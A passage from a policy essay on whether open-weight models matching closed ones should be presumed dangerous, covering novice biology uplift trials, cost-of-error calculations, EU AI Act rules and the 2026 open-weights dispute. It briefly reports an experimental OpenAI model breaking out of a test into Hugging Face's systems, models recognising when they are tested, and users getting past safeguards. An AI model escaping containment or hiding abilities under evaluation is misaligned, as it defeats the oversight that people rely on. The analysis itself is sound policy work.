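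On one task, a long virology exercise, the models gave no advantage. Participants without a model scored 58.2% and those with one scored 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues had given all the participants the main scientific paper the exercise was based on, so everyone had already passed the information stage of the chain. The researchers suggest that having the paper removed the need to search the literature, where a model would have helped.

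Nearly 90% of the novices with access to models gave no sign of trouble getting past the safeguards, so the closed models of mid-2025 also provided some of the help that an open-weight model offers. This doesn't show how well the stricter protections on later models work.

### Novices in a laboratory

The largest trial of hands-on work gives a much weaker result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants were randomly assigned to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). They had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.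 The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The trial tested Claude Opus 4, one of the reference models in this dispute, together with several others. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the developers' safety classifiers were turned off.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
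| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row is 4 people against 5, which is no evidence that the models helped anyone finish. The cell-growing result was statistically significant only among participants who attended regularly. But the group with models finished that task about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

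Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no effect and the doubling that Anterola and colleagues suggest as an example of a threshold, so the trial can't show whether the models of mid-2025 reached that threshold.

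The range is wide mainly because so few people finished. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and about 40% of the group with models to complete the core tasks. With the actual numbers, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared novices who had only the internet with novices who had the internet and OpenAI's o1, but it was also too small to give a significant result.

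The trial by Hong and colleagues and the computer study by Zhang and colleagues used models of the same generation, so better models can't explain the different results. Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that experts write the questions in most biology tests using precise technical terms, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The second is that beginners may not draw out everything a model can do. In this trial, 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph. The models also made mistakes and often recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn from video than from text.

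### Epoch AI's critique and the best reply to it

Epoch AI had raised much of this eight months before the laboratory results came out. It reviewed the biology tests of eight AI companies and concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. The public tests saturated quickly. The companies described many of the others so briefly that an outsider couldn't tell what they measured. Almost none of the tests dealt with physical obstacles, such as manual skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory.

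The critique implies that a low score is better evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. A model that can't answer the questions probably can't help a user much. But a user whose model scores high may still fail at everything the questions leave out. An open-weight model and a closed model with equally low scores are therefore probably both fairly harmless, while equally high scores don't establish that either is dangerous.

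The best reply is that a precaution like Anthropic's doesn't require strong evidence of danger. The tests cover a good part of the process of making a weapon, and strong results on that part make it hard to rule out danger on the rest. Epoch AI largely accepts this argument, and therefore thought Anthropic was mostly justified in activating ASL-3. It also suspected sceptics exaggerate the importance of manual skill, and noted that quite a lot of people already have access to suitable laboratories.

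Active Site's trial supports both sides. Experts had expected the cell-growing task to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded without one. This suggests that novices can pick up some tacit knowledge on their own. But nearly everyone failed the later tasks, with or without a model.

A laboratory trial can also overstate or understate the danger. Active Site supplied the building, equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, so the completion rates may be too high. But its participants were paid volunteers with eight weeks and a set timetable, and a determined group could work for years and might succeed more often.

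### What equal scores license

Two models that tie on a demanding test that is far from saturated probably give similar written help in its subject, and any doubt based on the score applies to both. The tie is much weaker evidence of how the models would compare in hands-on lab work, or on a test like the ones where Kimi K3 was well ahead of Beam.

A high biology score probably overstates the danger from novices who use the model. Models that beat experts on written tests gave novices a large advantage on computer-based tasks but, at best, a modest one in the laboratory. This applies equally to the open-weight and the closed model, so it doesn't justify treating them differently, though it is a reason to think both are less dangerous than their scores suggest.

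Biology scores probably overstate the danger less for trained users, who have the practical skills that novices lack. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help on tasks with possible harmful uses, although the experts still had to supply judgement. Scores may also understate the danger, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could go unnoticed as a result.

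The laboratory evidence is also getting old. Participants in Active Site's trial worked mostly with models from the first half of 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their result as a worst case. Reflection AI has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

A tie on a nearly saturated biology test tends to hide a gap in ability between the two models. The open-weight model is usually the weaker one, so the tie makes it look too dangerous relative to the closed model. But the score also leaves out the open-weight model's lack of safeguards and the further training its release allows, which makes it look too safe. The published trials don't show which error is larger.

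In a direct test, one group of novices would use the open-weight model and another would use the closed model while attempting the same laboratory work. If 5% of one group and 10% of the other could complete it, testers would need about 435 people per group, or 870 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The largest trial so far had just over a sixth as many people.

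## Who should have to prove what

A laboratory trial with 870 people would take many months to organise and run, but new open-weight models come out every few weeks. In the meantime, developers and governments have to assume something about each untested model, and that assumption determines who has to produce the evidence.

### Three rules

Under an automatic rule, an open-weight model that matches a closed model treated as over a danger threshold gets the same label, and no later test can remove it. Under a rebuttable presumption, the model gets the label at first, but its developer can remove it with evidence. Under a testing rule, nobody labels the model as over or under the threshold until someone has tested it directly for the danger in question.

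The automatic rule is quick and takes little effort to apply, but none of the main participants in the dispute fully defends it. It copies every mistake in the original label. If Anthropic later cleared Claude Opus 4, any open-weight model labeled by comparison with Opus 4 would stay restricted for no reason.

European legislators chose a presumption for the related purpose of deciding which developers have extra safety duties. Tse and colleagues also lean toward a presumption, since they use parity with the closed frontier to decide how closely a developer should examine its model. The usual mistake under a presumption is to delay a harmless model until its developer has gathered evidence. This is hardest on small developers, who can least afford the tests.

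The testing rule has the most support, but its supporters disagree about what should happen before the test. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants developers to test every sufficiently capable model before release. The companies behind an industry letter of July 2026 oppose "premature restrictions", which would leave developers free to publish untested models. A mistake under Amodei's approach usually delays a harmless model, while a mistake under the companies' approach can release a dangerous model that nobody can recall.

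### What each mistake costs

Take the made-up example in which the reference model has a 0.3 chance of having crossed the threshold, which gives an equal open-weight model a chance of 0.275. Let *p* be this second chance. Let *M* be the cost of a missed danger, meaning that people treat the model as safe when it has crossed, and let *F* be the cost of a false alarm. Treating the model as safe costs *p* × *M* on average, and treating it as crossed costs (1 − *p*) × *F*. Treating it as crossed is therefore the cheaper choice if

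*M* / *F* > (1 − *p*) / *p* = 0.725 / 0.275 ≈ 2.6.

If missing a danger is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to treat the model as dangerous even though it is probably harmless. This ratio is very sensitive to the evidence about the reference model.

| Chance that the reference model has crossed | Chance that the open-weight model has crossed | A missed danger must cost at least |
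|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 19 times a false alarm |
| 0.3 | 0.275 | 2.6 times |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | The same as a false alarm |
| 0.9 | 0.725 | 0.4 times |

A developer can still publish a model it has held back but can't undo a release, which raises the actual ratio of harm from a missed danger to harm from a false alarm. A false alarm does harm only through the benefits lost before someone corrects it. Suppose a missed danger does 1,000 units of harm in total, and holding back a harmless model does 10 units a month. The missed danger then does 100 times as much harm as a one-month false alarm and five times as much as a 20-month one. The ratio falls below 2.6 only after about 38 months.

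A missed danger would do less harm in a closed model, because the developer can add safeguards after release. If the 1,000 units of harm build up evenly over 20 months and the developer notices the problem after two, those safeguards can prevent most of the remaining 900.

Lost benefits lower the ratio. Some research on how models work internally requires the weights. Hospitals and other organisations with sensitive data may need a model that runs on their own machines, and speakers of less common languages may depend on someone adapting one for them. Open weights also have security benefits. According to Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a test in the summer of 2026 and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, which refused to analyse some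 of the malicious code, and then turned to a Chinese open-weight model. If a false alarm had kept that model from being published, the response to the attack would have been slower.

The ratio also depends on the kind of danger. Amodei worries that attackers could have a strong advantage in biology, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while defence takes years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme. Programmers can often fix a software flaw in days, so with equal evidence the case for a presumption is stronger in biology than in hacking. The marginal-risk argument is that *M* is small for the next release if attackers can already download an equally capable model.

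Open-weight developers are poorly placed to estimate the ratio for their own models, because they lose the benefits if a release is cancelled, while other people suffer most of the harm from a bad one. Competitors with closed models have the opposite incentive.

An accurate enough test can be better than either assumption. In the next table, *p* is still 0.275, *M* is still 1,000 and *F* is still 200. Testing is assumed to delay the release by a month, which counts as a loss of 10. The good test catches 80% of models that have crossed the threshold and wrongly flags 10% of those that haven't. The poor test catches 50% and wrongly flags 40%.

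| Policy | Calculation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 0.275 × 1,000 | 275 |
| Withhold for 20 months | 0.725 × 200 | 145 |
| Follow the good test | 10 + 0.275 × 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.725 × 0.1 × 200 | 79.5 |
| Follow the poor test | 10 + 0.275 × 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.725 × 0.4 × 200 | 205.5 |

Relying on a poor test to decide whether to release a model is worse than withholding the model. The case for a testing rule therefore depends on how good the tests are, and in biology nobody knows how often current tests miss a dangerous model.

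### How European law uses comparison

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs in this group if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. An open-weight model that equals the best closed models therefore falls under the same rules.

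The label obliges the developer to assess and reduce its model's risks, but it doesn't imply that the model could help anyone make a weapon. Although this resembles the automatic rule, European law uses parity only to decide who has to investigate, and the investigation then determines how dangerous the model is.

Capabilities are hard to measure, so Article 51 adds a shortcut. Regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations with decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion of its 753 billion parameters at a time, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so it would pass the mark after about 42 trillion tokens:

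6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (4.2 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁵.

A model that stays below the mark can still belong in the group on the strength of its test results.

The European Commission's *Article 52* puts the burden of proof on a developer that contests the classification. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. With the notification, it may argue that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the classification stands. The Commission can also designate models itself, and a developer that wants it to reconsider a designation must wait six months and give new, detailed reasons.

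The compute threshold is becoming outdated. It dates from 2023, and experts expected tens of models to pass it within months, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The Commission had listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but had not committed to changing it. The EU amended the Act in May 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the consolidated text of 27 July still has the figure of 10²⁵ and shows no amendment to either article.

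A study in the Commission research centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes identifying high-impact capabilities from benchmarks instead. The proposed method takes a varied set of test scores and applies principal components analysis, which finds the few combinations of scores on which models differ most. This would measure general ability more directly than a count of operations does, but it is still better suited to choosing which models to test than to judging their biological capabilities.

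### Reasoning from a safe model

The EU also has a code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on serious risks, lets a developer do less testing if its model resembles one already judged safe. The three-step argument also relies on similarity, but uses it to treat a model as suspect because it matches a dangerous one. The chapter sets strict conditions for the reduced testing, in two steps.

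First, the developer needs a "safe reference model", which must have passed a full risk assessment or been on the market before the chapter came out. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The code assumes this knowledge for the developer's own models and for any model on which the developer has everything needed for a full assessment, including the weights. There must also be no other good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

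Second, the new model must be "similarly safe or safer". It must not create a materially different way to cause harm. It must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on tests of general ability and the specific danger. The developer must also know of no difference in abilities, behaviour or safeguards that could materially raise the risk. Because these judgements are uncertain, the developer must add a sufficiently wide safety margin.

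Under the code, a developer can skip an assessment only if its model scores no higher than a reference model, but that alone isn't enough. For example, an open-weight developer couldn't skip a biology assessment just because its model scores no higher than Claude Opus 4, which was on the market before the chapter came out. The developer doesn't have Opus 4's weights or Anthropic's full test results, so it doesn't know enough about the reference model. It also can't reproduce Anthropic's monitoring and classifiers for people who download its own model, and this difference in safeguards could raise the risk.

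One provision works badly for open weights. If a reference model loses its status as safe, every developer that relied on it has six months to find another reference model or complete the full assessment. A closed developer can restrict its model during those months, but an open-weight developer would be assessing a model that thousands of people might already have copied.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The code remains voluntary, and following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Only official European standards could create one, and the Commission had not requested any for these models by October, according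 to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updates.

### The dispute of July 2026

The question of who has to prove what became a public dispute in the United States after Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* describes Silicon Valley's shock that a Chinese model came close to the performance of American models at a fraction of the cost. Reports followed that some American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

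On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published a letter opposing such restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). Google and OpenAI signed it the following weekend. In all, 77 organisations signed, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign.

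The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them on release and modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that prohibition is the wrong response because defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and many independent researchers will find more flaws than one company can. They add that closed models can also fail, through theft, misuse or faults that outsiders can't see. The signatories want protections to respond to "real and demonstrated harms", which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction.

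The weight of this burden depends on what "demonstrated" means. If a poor result in a laboratory trial counts, the signatories are asking for direct tests. If only actual damage counts, the standard may be tolerable for hacking, where small incidents give warning of larger ones, but less so for biology, where the first demonstration could be an epidemic.

Amodei replied on 27 July in a post that Anthropic published. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop misuse, because people who plan attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed mandatory tests for biological, cyber and alignment risks (whether a model acts as people intend) before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open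 or closed. Less capable models would be exempt. He wrote that whether open models pose a greater risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

Amodei's position rules out the automatic rule, but comparison still matters in two places. First, someone has to decide which models are "sufficiently capable" to need a test, and the obvious way is to compare them with the leading models, as the EU does. Second, the test may be inconclusive, as Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 were. Under Anthropic's policy, a closed model then gets the stronger protections, but Amodei does not say in his post what should happen to an open-weight model with the same result. If its developer may still publish it, the doubt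 counts in favour of release. If not, the developer has the burden of proof.

His critics attacked his motives more than this reasoning. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture". As Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) explains the charge, the company stokes fear of AI so that governments will adopt rules that only it can easily meet, which would eliminate start-ups and open-source competitors. (A DMV is an American office that licenses drivers and is notorious for its queues.)

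Anthropic has a commercial interest in this question, because capable models that people can download free compete with the ones it sells. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition. But the tests he proposes would also apply to Anthropic's models, and start-ups below the capability line would be exempt. The criticism is stronger in the case of an open-weight developer just above that line, because a large trial costs a developer that gives its model away as much as one that earns billions.

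A more practical objection is that the rule might not stop malicious actors. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restrictions on American developers were unlikely to keep comparable models from malicious actors elsewhere once such models were freely available. Amodei partly agrees. He wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thought China might cooperate because biological weapons threaten it too. Without such cooperation, a testing rule delays the developers who comply and prevents only part of the harm.

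### Z.ai's two weeks

Less than three weeks after Amodei's post, the Chinese developer Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 without any legal order to do so. Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, and wrote in the model card that the model's cyber ability grew "faster than we expected". Axios reported that the company then gave selected security partners access and delayed the release of the weights by two weeks.

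Z.ai's own scores show why a tie on one benchmark is a poor basis for a verdict. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws in software, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6%. If each model attempted all 1,507 tasks once, the margin of error on the difference between any two is about 2.6 points, so the three are tied within that margin. ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks. With six hours per task, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 130 of 869 tasks (15%), while the best closed model in Z.ai's comparison succeeded on 293 (34%). The margin of error on that difference is about four points.

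GLM-5.3 thus matched the closed models at finding flaws but was far behind at exploiting them. The tie may overstate GLM-5.3's relative ability, because Z.ai labels the Fable score "w/ fallback", which suggests that a different model took over when Fable's safeguards blocked a task.

The ExploitGym result also doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is below OpenAI's High threshold for hacking. OpenAI rates GPT-5.6 Sol as High, but Sol could be well above the threshold, so a weaker model could be above it too.

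The delay resembles the testing rule because Z.ai acted on what its own tests found, and a false alarm would have made users wait only two weeks. But the company alone chose the tests and the partners, and it announced the length of the delay in advance. Two weeks are enough to find faults and repair some, but a fixed date makes it hard to stop the release over a bad result. Z.ai's reasons also concerned hacking, not biology.

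### A presumption that evidence can overturn

A presumption can be as fast as a comparison and as accurate as a test, provided the comparison is good enough to justify shifting the burden of proof. Four conditions for shifting it seem reasonable.

| Condition | What it requires | A comparison that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Same domain | Tests of the danger that the threshold covers | Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra on a general index |
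| Same tests | Identical versions of several tests with room at the top, preferably from one tester | Scores from two developers' own reports |
| Comparable elicitation | Refusals off, and similar tools and computing budgets for both models | A bare open-weight model against a product with a browser |
| Scores equal within error | A margin of error small enough to reveal a gap that matters | Two models that tie on 30 questions |

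The EU code sets a useful standard for elicitation. It says testers should draw out at least as much ability as the relevant attackers could, by adjusting prompts, tools and computing time and by training the model further. They should also test the model with tools like those people are likely to use with it. This addresses a concern of Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, who told Hall that much of the danger lies in the software around a model.

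The fourth condition needs care because a bad test can make unequal models look equal. Suppose a closed model gets 60% and an open-weight model gets 50%. On a test of 100 questions, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −4 to 24 points, which includes zero, so a careless tester would call the models equal. With 1,500 questions, the interval runs from about 6 to 14 points, which clearly shows that the closed model is better. A tester should therefore set in advance the largest gap that would still count as parity, say five points, and find parity only if the whole interval for the closed model's lead is below it. Neither test would establish parity by this standard.

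The most informative reference model is the weakest one that its developer firmly judges to be over the threshold. Matching a much stronger model would be sufficient but isn't necessary, and matching a model that its developer labeled only as a precaution leaves *p* low.

Whoever claims parity should have to show that these conditions hold. Once they have, the developer should have to rebut the presumption before publishing the weights. Outsiders can run the comparison in time only if they have access to the model before its release, as the British and American institutes had with Kimi K3. If a developer refuses such access, outsiders have to rely on its own pre-release scores.

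The developer should know from the start what would overturn the presumption:

- A direct test in which the open-weight model, with refusals removed, search tools attached and extra training in the dangerous subject, stays below a mark that counts as a rule-out. Scores that are merely below the reference model's remove the ground for the presumption, but they don't show that the model is safe.
- A trial with people that is large enough to exclude the uplift named in the threshold. If the threshold is a doubling of a novice's chances, the whole margin of error has to be below two.
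- A finding by the reference model's developer that the reference model is below the threshold after all.
- Proof that the parity was false, for example because the closed model refused questions or the open-weight model had trained on them.

A high refusal rate in the released version, licence terms, and filters on the developer's own service should not count as evidence that an open-weight model is below a danger threshold. The fact that an equally capable model is already public should not count either, because it is relevant only to marginal risk.

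A presumption also needs a time limit, or it will decide the outcome for any developer that can't afford a large trial. In the example with *M* at 1,000, a month's delay lost 10 units, and withholding a harmless model for 20 months lost 200. A government that imposes the presumption could therefore pay for the tests or review the case after a fixed period. It would have to say beforehand whether the weights stay closed if the results are still unclear.
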